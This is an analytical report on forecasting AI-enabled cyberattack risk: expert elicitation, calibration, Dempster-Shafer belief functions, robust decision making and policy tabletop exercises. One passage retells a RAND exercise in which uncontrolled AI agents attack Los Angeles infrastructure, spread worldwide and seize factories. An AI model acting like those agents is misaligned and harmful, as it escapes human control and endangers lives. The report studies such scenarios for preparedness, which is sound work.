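Expert C gives the narrowest ranges but receives no weight, because six of the ten true values fell outside them. Expert B's ranges should have missed one true value in ten but missed four, yet B still receives a fifth of the weight. Ten questions are too few to identify any but the most poorly calibrated experts.

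Weights chosen to fit the test questions will look good on those same questions, so researchers check them by cross-validation. They set the weights with some of the test questions and score the result on the others. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of them on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen less than once in 1,000 tries.

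Robert Clemen found weaker support for performance weights in 2008. He left out one test question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in only nine. A result at least that good would happen by chance about 21% of the time. Supporters of Cooke's method replied that leaving out single questions is unfair to it, because an expert who got the omitted question badly wrong scores better on the remaining ones and so gets more weight when the method is tested on that question.

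Colson and Cooke's larger sample is the better evidence. On the questions held back, the performance-weighted answers scored better overall than the equal-weight answers because their ranges were much narrower, although they were somewhat less well calibrated. Narrower ranges are worth somewhat worse calibration when estimating next year's ransomware losses, but not when studying catastrophes, where the main concern is outcomes outside the range.

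Neither SaferAI nor GovAI weighted its experts by performance. SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises for practice and then counted everyone equally, while GovAI reported medians for each group. Halstead and Righetti cite a recent study suggesting that prediction markets get most of their accuracy from a small number of skilled traders, which is a reason to identify the skilled people.

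### SaferAI's nine experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one of the nine risk models, which covered ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving 50 best guesses and 50 ranges with the reasoning behind them, and then repeat the exercise. Murray and colleagues shortened the list by skipping factors whose baseline probability was already 85% or more, but a single model could still take up to a month of part-time work.

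The experts wrote their first estimates on their own, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters who questioned their reasons, and then revised their estimates alone.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage from an attack, than about the chance that a step succeeds. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. If a step already works 65% of the time, AI can raise its success rate by at most 35 percentage points, but one expert can say that AI will attract two new gangs and another can say 50. The closer agreement on probabilities therefore doesn't show that experts understand break-ins better than criminal recruitment.

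Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts recognised when their estimates were unusual. They argue that an expert whose best guess is far from the group's average should give a wider range. For each expert, they measured the correlation between the distance from the average and the width of the range, and found values from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts apparently widened their ranges when their guesses were far from the average, and others didn't. As Murray and colleagues acknowledge, the correlation doesn't measure accuracy. It also unfairly penalises an expert whose guess is unusual because they know something the others don't.

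One participant gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of AI capability. The participant may have thought it through and decided that AI makes no difference to that factor, or may have been tired after dozens of questions. It helps to have a facilitator who can ask which it was.

The nine experts who accepted the invitation can't represent their profession. The 34 who didn't take part may have been busier, more sceptical of the exercise or bound by secrecy, and nobody knows how their answers would have differed. The study is best read as a test of the procedure and a collection of the participants' reasons for their judgements.

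### When the experts are language models

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of a human panel. The model played five cybersecurity experts, each with a written profile. One sample profile describes a "red team operator", someone paid to attack companies to test their security, who cares about stealth and what works in practice. SaferAI prompted the model to analyse the benchmark task, estimate the factor, and check its own answer for over- or under-confidence.

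SaferAI could compare these simulated experts with real ones only on the small-company ransomware model. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Together, these gaps made the human experts' estimates of how much AI would raise total risk larger, in places by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did and, unlike the humans, didn't become much less certain when asked about more powerful AI.

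If the same pattern holds in the other eight scenarios, SaferAI's results for them are too low and the ranges are too narrow. Murray and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that the results are too low.

Some of the simulated answers were also inconsistent. The model sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt stated that this AI could solve all the easier ones too. The human experts rarely did this, but they saw all the tasks side by side, which made it easy to keep their estimates consistent.

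Agreement among five simulated experts is weak evidence because all five are the same model. A panel of *n* experts whose errors have correlation *r* is equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. If *r* is 0.9, five simulated experts are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Even nine human experts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only about 2.6. The five profiles are useful mainly for checking whether the answer depends on the wording of the prompt.

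A second round of estimates didn't improve the simulated experts' answers, so SaferAI dropped it. This may be because the simulated experts were five copies of one model, and so lacked the differences in knowledge that make discussion useful among people.

Agreement between the model and the humans is stronger evidence, since their errors have different sources. But both had seen the same baseline figures. If a baseline is 65% and everyone adjusts it slightly upward, their answers will be close even if none of them has relevant knowledge.

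SaferAI also ran other checks on the simulated experts. Murray and colleagues report that they could tell hard benchmark tasks from easy ones, raised their estimates for stronger attackers and lowered them for better defences, and closely followed the trends and reasoning of one of two human groups in an earlier exercise. Their answers also changed little when SaferAI swapped one benchmark for another that tests similar skills. These results show that the estimates are consistent, but testing their accuracy would require questions whose answers became known after the model's training ended, preferably put to models from several developers.

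### GovAI's survey

Halstead and Righetti ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. They invited 33 people and paid them about $700 each on average. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts replied, although two of the experts answered only a shorter version. In a second wave in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and four experts replied. Halstead and Righetti ran the second wave partly to let people take account of Anthropic's report on the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

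For the central question, respondents had to imagine that a study at the end of 2025 had found that the best AI models let 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work, and that anyone could download these models without safeguards. Under that condition, the median probability of at least one $10 billion worm in 2026 roughly tripled. The median for total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

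These figures come from at most 21 people, all in the first wave, and describe a world that most respondents thought was years away. Someone who expects a capability in 2031 has to picture it arriving in 2025, and might assume that everything else stays the same and defenders have had no time to prepare. The question as written also allows a respondent to assume that defenders would have powerful AI too.

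Respondents also judged two policies: keeping the models on the company's own servers, with safeguards, and giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before a public release. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought each policy would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months was long enough, and some pointed out that the eventual release would undo much of the benefit.

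In the second wave, experts judged which kinds of actors could launch a worm and which would want to. In the next table, "Willing" means the chance that at least one actor of that kind would launch a data-damaging worm within a year if it could. "Able" means the chance that any given actor of that kind could develop an elite exploit within a year, assuming no further progress in AI.

| | Authors | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
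|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups and other OC3 actors: willing | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Criminal groups and other OC3 actors: able | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| States such as North Korea (OC4): willing | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| States such as North Korea (OC4): able | 33% | 27% | 70% |
| Leading states (OC5): willing | 3% | 35% | 5% |
| Leading states (OC5): able | 95% | 94% | 95% |

Halstead and Righetti report broad agreement on the size of the risk and strong disagreement about its parts. A rough calculation suggests that the groups also agree less closely on the size of the risk than this implies. With each group's median answers as inputs, including those about the remaining work of building a worm, GovAI's worm model gives a yearly chance of a worm of about 38% for the experts, 26% for the superforecasters and 4% for the authors. Multiplying medians is crude, since no single person gave all of those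 answers, but the method alone is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap.

The experts attribute most of the risk to leading states, while the superforecasters attribute most of it to criminals and mid-tier states. A government would therefore focus on deterring Russia and China if it accepted the experts' view, but on criminal gangs if it accepted the superforecasters' view.

The historical record slightly supports the lower estimates. Halstead and Righetti's dataset contains no major worm from 2018 to 2023. If the yearly chance had been 38% throughout, the probability of six years without one would have been about 6%. At a yearly chance of 26% it would have been about 17%, and at 4% about 78%.

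When the authors agree with the respondents, they didn't always reach their estimates independently. They had little evidence on how capable criminal groups and mid-tier states are, so they moved their own estimates towards the survey's.

A median of only four experts' answers is also very sensitive to who replies. Some experts put the probability that mid-tier states can develop elite exploits at 1% to 5%, while others put it above 50%. Suppose the four answers were 2%, 4%, 50% and 60%. The median would be 27%, the figure in the table, although none of the four experts would believe it. If the expert who said 2% had not replied, the median would have been 50%.

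Halstead and Righetti used convenience sampling, recruiting experts who were available and easy to reach. Some of them had already commented on drafts of the report. People in the authors' network may share the authors' concerns, and the people who know most about what states can do are often not allowed to talk about it. The direction of the resulting bias is unknown. A larger sample recruited in the same way would make the medians more stable but would not remove the bias.

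The superforecasters partly remedy this, since they qualified through past forecasting scores rather than personal contacts. But they earned those scores on geopolitical questions, where they got feedback, and nobody can score their predictions about a hypothetical study.

### How the forecasts have fared

The survey also asked when AI would reach the 25% condition. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029. Anthropic's Mythos model appeared within months of the last replies, and Halstead and Righetti now call both dates conservative. They don't think AI has met the condition, because nobody has released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they find it hard to rule out that such a version would.

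It would be unfair to call the forecasters wrong. A median of 2031 means a 50% chance of an earlier date, and someone who gave that median might still have put 15% on 2026. Only their full distributions would show how surprised they should be. The question is also still unresolved, because nobody has run the study that its condition describes.

Still, the miss fits a pattern. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a large tournament on existential risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its 2025 follow-up, checked the questions that had come due and found that both superforecasters and subject experts had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. On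 a benchmark of competition mathematics, the superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the level that AI achieved, and the experts 21.4%.

Most experts in the Institute's 2025 survey on AI and biological weapons also underestimated AI progress. They expected AI to match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems only after 2030, but a test found that a model already had.

Correcting for this by moving forecasts earlier is probably sensible for dates at which AI passes some test. It is much less clear that attack forecasts should move too, because a worm also needs someone willing to release it, and there is no comparable evidence that forecasters underestimate willingness. An analyst who thinks the 2031 date is five years late should update the date but leave the tripling alone until there is a reason to change it.

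Newer warnings are harder to check than the survey. Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take control of the internet by September 2027 at the latest. But "might be able to" doesn't specify a probability, and nobody can observe an ability that is never used, so his critics and supporters will both be able to claim they were right. He could have made a forecast by giving, for example, a 5% chance that AI agents will disable a named set of internet services for more than 24 hours before that date.

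### Good scores on common events

Forecasters earn their reputations on events that happen fairly often. If someone gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events and about 70 of them happen, that person is well calibrated at 70%. This result gives almost no information about whether to trust the same person's estimate of a 1% event.

Suppose two forecasters judge 100 unrelated dangers, each over one year, and one gives every danger a 1% chance while the other gives 3%. The chance that none of the 100 happens is 37% if the true figure is 1% and 5% if it is 3%. Even a hundred forecasts may therefore fail to show which forecaster is more accurate, although their estimates of expected loss differ by a factor of three. For a single danger, such as a $100 billion attack on the American grid, the same test would take a century, and both the grid and the attackers would change in that time.

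Scoring rules also barely distinguish between small probabilities. The most common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't. When a rare event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% receives a penalty of 0.0001 and one who said 0.1% receives 0.000001, although the first forecast implies ten times as much expected damage for the same event. In a tournament with ordinary questions, a single mediocre forecast about an election outweighs that difference in penalties, so a person can win tournaments for years while habitually rounding 0.1% up to 1%, or 1% down to zero.

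Forecasting common events and forecasting unprecedented attacks may also require different skills. For a common event, a good forecaster looks up how often similar things have happened and adjusts a little. For an unprecedented attack, the forecaster mostly has to decide what counts as similar. In the Institute's tournament, people's accuracy on the questions that came due showed no clear relationship with how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, so the scores couldn't be used to decide which group to believe about that risk.

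Cooke's test questions are also limited, because an analyst can write them only about past events. Someone who knows last year's ransomware payments to within 10% has shown a good grasp of ransomware, but may not be good at forecasting catastrophic AI-enabled attacks.

Analysts can score forecasts of the more common events that could lead to a catastrophe. They could ask the same panel every three months whether a model will get through a defended test network, how many water utilities will report an intrusion, and how long the median utility will take to install an urgent fix. Two years of answers would show which panel members understand those steps. Analysts would still have to rely on judgement to estimate the probability that all the steps occur in one attack.

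## Reporting ignorance separately from probability

A probability alone doesn't show how much the expert who gave it knows, so intelligence agencies add a confidence rating. In the policy brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues that analysts should instead put a number on their ignorance. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.

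### A die with three hidden sides

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You could give three different numbers for a star on the next roll:

- **Belief** is the weight of evidence for a claim. You know of one star among six sides, so your Belief is 1/6.
- **Probability** is your estimate of how likely the star is. A third of the sides you have seen have stars, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.
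- **Plausibility** is one minus the weight of evidence against a claim. Two of the six sides can't produce a star, so the Plausibility is 4/6.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, the share of the die you haven't seen. If you had seen every side, all three numbers would be the same.

Lohn records such a judgement as a triplet, [*C*, *N*, *I*], whose values add up to one. *C* is certainty that the event happens, *N* is certainty that it doesn't, and *I* is ignorance. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief equals *C*, and Plausibility equals *C* + *I*.

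Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed this mathematics, known as Dempster-Shafer theory, in the 1960s and 1970s. It fits most naturally when the evidence comes from a witness who may be unreliable. Suppose an AI company reports that hackers used its model, and an analyst considers the report 80% reliable. The triplet is [0.8, 0, 0.2]. The remaining 20% counts as ignorance because an unreliable report isn't evidence that the hackers didn't use the model.

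Lohn thinks triplets could explain some disagreements. In one study, people concerned about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 25%, and sceptics put it at 0.1%. The concerned group's triplet could be [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics' [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], which would give both groups the same Belief. They would then agree on the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much they don't know. But nobody asked either group for triplets, and Lohn infers from their arguments that their Beliefs probably differed.

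### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A assigns 15% to a catastrophe and expert B assigns 20%, and both assign the remainder to no catastrophe. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. To combine them, the analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other.

| | B: catastrophe (0.20) | B: no catastrophe (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
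| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The conflict adds up to 0.29. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards it and scales up the rest, so Belief is 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 0.042. Plausibility is also 0.042, because neither expert reported any ignorance. Under Ron Yager's rule, the analyst moves the conflict into ignorance. The triplet becomes [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

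The rules differ in how they handle contradictions between sources. An analyst using Dempster's rule assumes that the sources can't really contradict each other, and so rules out every combination in which they do. With Yager's rule, the analyst takes a contradiction to mean that at least one source is wrong, without knowing which. Yager's assumption is more realistic when the sources are two people guessing about an unprecedented attack.

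The result depends even more on what the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80%. If they meant "I don't know", the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80]. These don't conflict, so both rules give a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. The same estimates of 15% and 20% can therefore produce a Belief of 0.03 or 0.32, which is a good reason to ask experts what they meant by the remainder.

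Lohn also considers a case where the analyst treats both experts as only 30% reliable and assigns the other 70% to ignorance. The conflict then shrinks to 0.026, and the choice of rule hardly matters, with belief at 0.078 under Dempster's rule and 0.076 under Yager's.

The figure of 0.042 has another problem, which Lohn doesn't discuss. It is lower than either expert's estimate because the calculation treats 15% and 20% as evidence against a catastrophe. That is right if both experts started from 50% and learned separate facts that lowered their estimates. But suppose they both started from 1%, a more natural starting point for a rare disaster, and learned separate facts that raised their estimates to 15% and 20%. By Bayes' theorem, the combined probability is then about 81%. The triplets don't record where the experts started, so the analyst can't tell which calculation is right.

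### When the experts share their evidence

Both rules also require independent sources. If an analyst had rated each newspaper report of the supposed Illinois water-pump attack 60% reliable, Dempster's rule would have raised Belief in the attack to 84% after two reports and 94% after three, even though all the reports traced back to the same log entry.

Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who have read the same evidence and interpreted it differently. The analyst raises each expert's numbers to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the corresponding numbers together, and rescales the results to add up to one. The weights must also add up to one. With two equally weighted experts, this means taking the square root of each product before rescaling. Pooling the two discounted experts' numbers, [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. The pooled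 Belief lies between theirs, whereas Dempster's rule raised it above both.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, make the same distinction for ordinary probabilities. They recommend logarithmic pooling when opinions rest on shared information, and multiplying without taking roots when each person has private information. For the experts at 15% and 20%, the first method gives about 17% and the second about 4%. Specialists in AI-enabled attacks mostly read the same test results and company reports, so logarithmic pooling will usually suit them better.

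A weakness of this pooling method is that if one expert in ten puts *C* at zero, the pooled Belief is zero whatever the other nine think. Its main attraction is external Bayesianity, which means that if everyone learns the same fact, the result is the same whether the experts update before the pooling or the analyst updates afterwards. Lohn misdescribes this property as meaning that the order of combining experts doesn't matter. He contrasts this with averaging, but in his example ordinary averages also come out the same in either order.

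### From a triplet back to a probability

Decision-makers will often still want a probability. Lohn calculates it as *p* = *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*), which leaves ignorance out. For the die, this gives the sensible answer of 1/3.

The formula fails badly when there is a little evidence on one side and none on the other. The triplet [0.01, 0, 0.99] describes someone who has one faint reason to expect an attack and knows almost nothing else, yet the formula gives a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes gives 0.01 + 0.495, or 50.5%, which is less absurd but still far too high for most catastrophes.

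The formula is also unstable when ignorance is high. Lohn uses [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] as an example of a 25% probability. Moving just 0.001 from *N* to *C* doubles the probability to 50%. The formula works for the die because the visible sides are a reasonable guide to the hidden ones, but the known evidence about catastrophic attacks isn't a fair sample of the unknown evidence.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayesian networks, gives a better conversion in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990). He interprets "the evidence supports this claim to degree *p*" as multiplying the odds by 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.01, the odds rise by about 1%, so an estimate of one in 1,000 barely changes, as it should when the evidence is faint. But this method requires a starting probability, which is the number that experts on unprecedented attacks find hardest to supply.

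### Zadeh's doctors and Pearl's sandwich

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, retell his example of two doctors who examine the same patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives 1% to a brain tumour. The doctors agree only on the tumour, so when the analyst discards the conflict, Belief in a tumour becomes 100%. Likewise, if one investigator were 99% sure that a gang caused a blackout, another were 99% sure that a foreign state did, and each gave 1% to a disgruntled employee, the rule would produce 100% Belief that the employee did it.

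Yager's rule gives the tumour 0.0001 and assigns the other 0.9999 to ignorance, which is a more honest summary of the disagreement.

One defence of Dempster's rule is that the fault lies in the doctors' inputs, because each gave the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If both are right to do so, a tumour is the only possibility left, and multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same result. If the analyst instead considers each doctor 90% reliable and discounts their reports accordingly, Belief in a tumour under Dempster's rule falls from 100% to about 1%. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting doesn't fix the rule when conflict stays high, and that no theory determines in advance how much conflict is too much.

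Pearl's criticism is more fundamental because it applies to Belief itself. He interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence *proves* a claim, which can differ greatly from the probability that the claim is true. In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will guess which by tossing a coin, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50%, but his Belief in winning is zero, because neither heads nor tails proves that he wins while the sandwich is unknown. If Mary tells him which sandwich she made, his Belief rises to 1/2 whether it is ham or turkey, though his chance of winning is still 50%. Someone who acted on Belief would pay for this useless news. A utility company that set its security budget by Belief could likewise pay for a useless consultant's report.

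Pearl also showed that the gap between Belief and Plausibility can close while the ignorance remains. In his example, one of three prisoners is guilty, with equal probability for each, and a jailer names prisoner 2 as innocent. If prisoner 3 is guilty, the jailer had to name prisoner 2. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. The probability that prisoner 1 is guilty could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2, yet Dempster's rule sets both Belief and Plausibility at exactly 1/2. This undermines Lohn's use of the gap as a measure of ignorance, at least once an analyst has started combining evidence.

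Lohn quotes Pearl's remark that Belief and Plausibility offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But in his next sentence, Pearl says that the available methods of combining evidence can't use this richness, and that simpler methods based on likelihoods challenge them.

Belief is most useful when a decision requires proof. A government deciding whether to retaliate for a blackout needs to know whether its evidence establishes who caused it. Evidence that only makes one suspect more likely than the others may not be enough.

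### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians reply that probability can already express ignorance. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that a stated P(doom) measures how strongly someone believes a claim given the evidence, rather than how often the event happens. An analyst can show how firm the belief is by giving a distribution instead of a single number.

If each hidden side of the die independently has a one in three chance of being a star, there is a 30% chance that the die has one star, 44% that it has two, 22% that it has three and 4% that it has four. The chance of rolling a star therefore ranges from 1/6 to 4/6, the same limits as Belief and Plausibility, but the distribution also shows how likely each value is. The average chance of rolling a star is 1/3.

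Lohn answers that distributions impose a structure that analysts can rarely justify. The one-in-three probability for each hidden side was an assumption. Sentz and Ferson give the example of an expert who thinks there is a 30% chance that component A caused a failure and knows nothing about components B and C. Splitting the remaining 70% evenly gives B and C 35% each, which is a precise claim about two components the expert knows nothing about.

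That is a fair complaint about any single distribution, but an analyst can try several and report how much the answer changes. SaferAI's wide ranges for ransomware damage already express a lot of ignorance, and they can go straight into a risk model. Triplets for many linked steps are much harder to combine, and nobody has a track record with them. Lohn acknowledges that analysts have more practice calibrating probabilities, and says his main aim is clearer communication rather than accuracy.

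Lohn's two extra questions matter more for that aim than the combination rules. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event. A danger that nobody has studied has a Plausibility of 1, so a government that set its priorities by Plausibility would put the least-studied dangers first. Lohn expects some "alarmingly large" values and suggests that they may motivate more aggressive policy.

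### Where a catastrophic attack falls

Lohn thinks probability often suits ordinary cyber intrusions, because they are common enough for statistics and their causal chains are clear enough to reason about. Attackers' motives, new methods and complicated networks still leave plenty of ignorance. For existential risks from AI, he thinks ignorance dominates.

Some parts of a catastrophic AI-enabled attack are well documented, but others are not. Stolen passwords and break-ins to office networks happen all the time. There are no comparable records of AI agents coordinating intrusions at 50 power stations, or of attackers who might want them to.

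An analyst can therefore give a well-documented step a single probability and a poorly documented step a triplet. In an invented example, records from similar utilities suggest a 30% yearly chance that attackers get into a water utility's office network. The evidence that they could then stop the pumps is thin, so the analyst gives that step the triplet [0.05, 0.35, 0.60] for success, failure and unknown. Belief in a successful attack is 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5%, and Plausibility is 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. Almost all of the gap comes from the second step, so testing the control system would narrow it more than better statistics on break-ins would.

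The gap doesn't always affect the decision. Training staff to run the pumps by hand breaks even at a yearly chance of 0.4%, so it is worth its cost at either figure. But suppose replacing the control system would cost $5 million a year and prevent a $50 million loss. That would be worth the cost only if the yearly chance were above 10%, and the evidence isn't enough to establish whether it is.

### Choosing without ranking the scenarios

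Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for choices like this. *A novel multi-stage multi-scenario multi-objective optimisation framework for adaptive robust decision-making* (Shavazipour and Stewart, 2023) defines "deep uncertainty" as uncertainty so great that nobody can confidently know the probabilities. Analysts look for a measure that does acceptably across many scenarios, instead of ranking the scenarios by probability and preparing for the most likely.

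In robust decision making, analysts start with a few candidate plans and work out how each would perform in a wide range of futures, often thousands of simulated ones. They then look for the conditions that each plan's failures have in common, change the plan to handle those conditions where they can, and compare the weaknesses that remain. They judge likelihood last, and only for conditions that would change which plan they choose.

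In the following invented example, a water utility can afford one of two defences. The figures are total costs in millions of dollars, including the price of the defence.

| | Ransomware locks billing | A known method stops the pumps | An unknown flaw lets attackers stop the pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network monitoring | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Backups and manual operation | 4 | 10 | 12 |

Monitoring is cheaper in two of the three scenarios but fails when attackers use a flaw it can't detect. If the utility can survive a loss of up to $15 million, only backups and manual operation are acceptable in every scenario.

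Two formal rules both favor backups here. Under the max-min rule, the utility picks the option with the least costly worst case, which is $12 million for backups and $50 million for monitoring. Under min-max regret, it compares each option with the best one for each scenario and picks the one with the smallest maximum excess cost. Backups could cost at most $5 million more than necessary, and monitoring $38 million. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods used in climate economics, warns that max-min is often too conservative. A utility that followed it strictly would spend heavily to save a little in the worst scenario, however far-fetched.

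If exactly one of these scenarios will happen, and the two at the left of the table are equally likely, monitoring is cheaper on average only if the chance of the unknown flaw is below about 10%. The utility's experts therefore only need to judge whether the chance is above or below that threshold. They don't have to agree on whether it is 15% or 40%, because backups cost less on average in either case.

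The method still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the scenarios. Leaving out the unknown flaw would make monitoring the better option in every remaining scenario, which implicitly gives the flaw a probability of zero. Including every imaginable disaster would leave no acceptable option.

The range of risk estimates also has to include both negligible and high risk. A post on AI Snake Oil, a newsletter sceptical of claims about AI, argued that governments should adopt policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Better backups at water utilities would clearly be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, but they would do little for a region that had lost its electricity for a week.

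## What tabletop and live exercises show

A plan to run a city's pumps by hand works only if the staff remember how to do it and someone has the authority to give the order. A utility can check both by rehearsing the plan. Participants in a tabletop exercise talk through their decisions as a scripted crisis unfolds, while those in a live exercise defend working computer systems against an attacking team.

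### From script to exercise

The organisers divide the scenario into turns and decide what the participants will know in each. Suppose the water utility holds a tabletop exercise with two turns. In the first, billing has failed and one pump is giving odd readings. The manager, the control engineer and an official from the mayor's office say what they would do. Partway through the turn, the facilitator tells them that a newspaper is asking whether the water is safe. Organisers call new information like this an "inject". In the second turn, the pumps stop.

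Observers record where the group gets stuck, for example because nobody knows who can order the control system disconnected at 3 a.m. In a debrief, participants discuss what they would do differently.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes RAND's "Day After" exercises, which are two-hour sessions for 10 to 16 people, who don't have to prepare. In the runs it reports, participants played the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. An expert briefed the group at the start of each turn, and notetakers recorded the discussion.

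### Ministers and a misused AI model

RAND Europe used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with the UK's AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila as partners. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report that each session put 15 to 20 senior officials in the role of cabinet ministers. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers' government had some leverage over FlowGPT's developer because it had funded the company. In the second turn, the government lost that leverage when a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download.

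Participants had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they faced one or a routine operational problem. They couldn't work out which systems to protect first because national agencies had no assessment of how exposed those systems were to AI-enabled attacks. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. International negotiations moved too slowly to help.

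The delay over the threshold is the most convincing of these findings because observers watched it happen. The exercise adds little evidence for the conclusion that governments need their own experts to evaluate AI models, though that conclusion may well be right. Players had to rely on the developer's account of its model, but that seems to have been part of the setup, and AISI is itself a government body that evaluates models.

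### The same crisis four times

Smith and colleagues ran their "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, investigators confirm that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

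The runs differed mostly in who played. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior, while the fourth consisted of 11 officials. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options it offered to sharpen the discussion.

| Raised in | Issue |
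|---|---|
| All four runs | Who attacked, and whether more attacks were coming |
| All four runs | Whether the government could shut down selected machines and infrastructure |
| All four runs | How to attack the AI agents, and how to restore services from backups |
| All four runs | The need for a private channel to China about rogue AI |
| Two runs | How the public would react |
| Two runs | Whether built-in shutdown switches would threaten security or civil rights |
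| One run | Whether communications would still work |

The number of groups that raised an issue is a poor guide to its importance. All four groups recommended responses that required close coordination with companies and foreign governments, but only one pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks needed for that coordination.

The script withheld the attacker's identity and asked players how to respond without it, so they were almost bound to raise the need to identify the attacker, which RAND reports as having "emerged" from the discussions. The conflict between their preferred responses is more informative. Players who suspected China wanted to move forces quickly to pre-empt action in places such as the Taiwan Strait, but if the attackers were terrorists or rogue AI agents, players wanted China's help.

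The groups also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. This is close to robust decision making, though they had no simulations to test how well each measure would work.

Players in every run doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. Their doubts are more credible because the fourth group was made up entirely of officials, whereas junior analysts might not know what the government can do. To decide what to protect, the players fell back on the government's standard list of infrastructure sectors, which doesn't identify the most vulnerable systems.

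In the second turn, the players get a confirmed answer within a week, which they might not get in a real crisis. In the Illinois water-pump case, for example, the first official answer was wrong.

### An AI agent plays Beijing

On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran a game for members of two US congressional committees, with an AI agent as the opponent. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent's training material included Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario began in summer 2027, with China effectively quarantining Taiwan and preparing to disrupt the transport networks American forces would need.

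Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten targets. Five were physical, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved data or AI, such as logistics software and stolen credentials. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. Over three moves, the agent attacked West Coast ports, then the software and IT services that connect shippers to terminals, and finally the data used to schedule cargo. The first move disrupted the ports for about three to five days.

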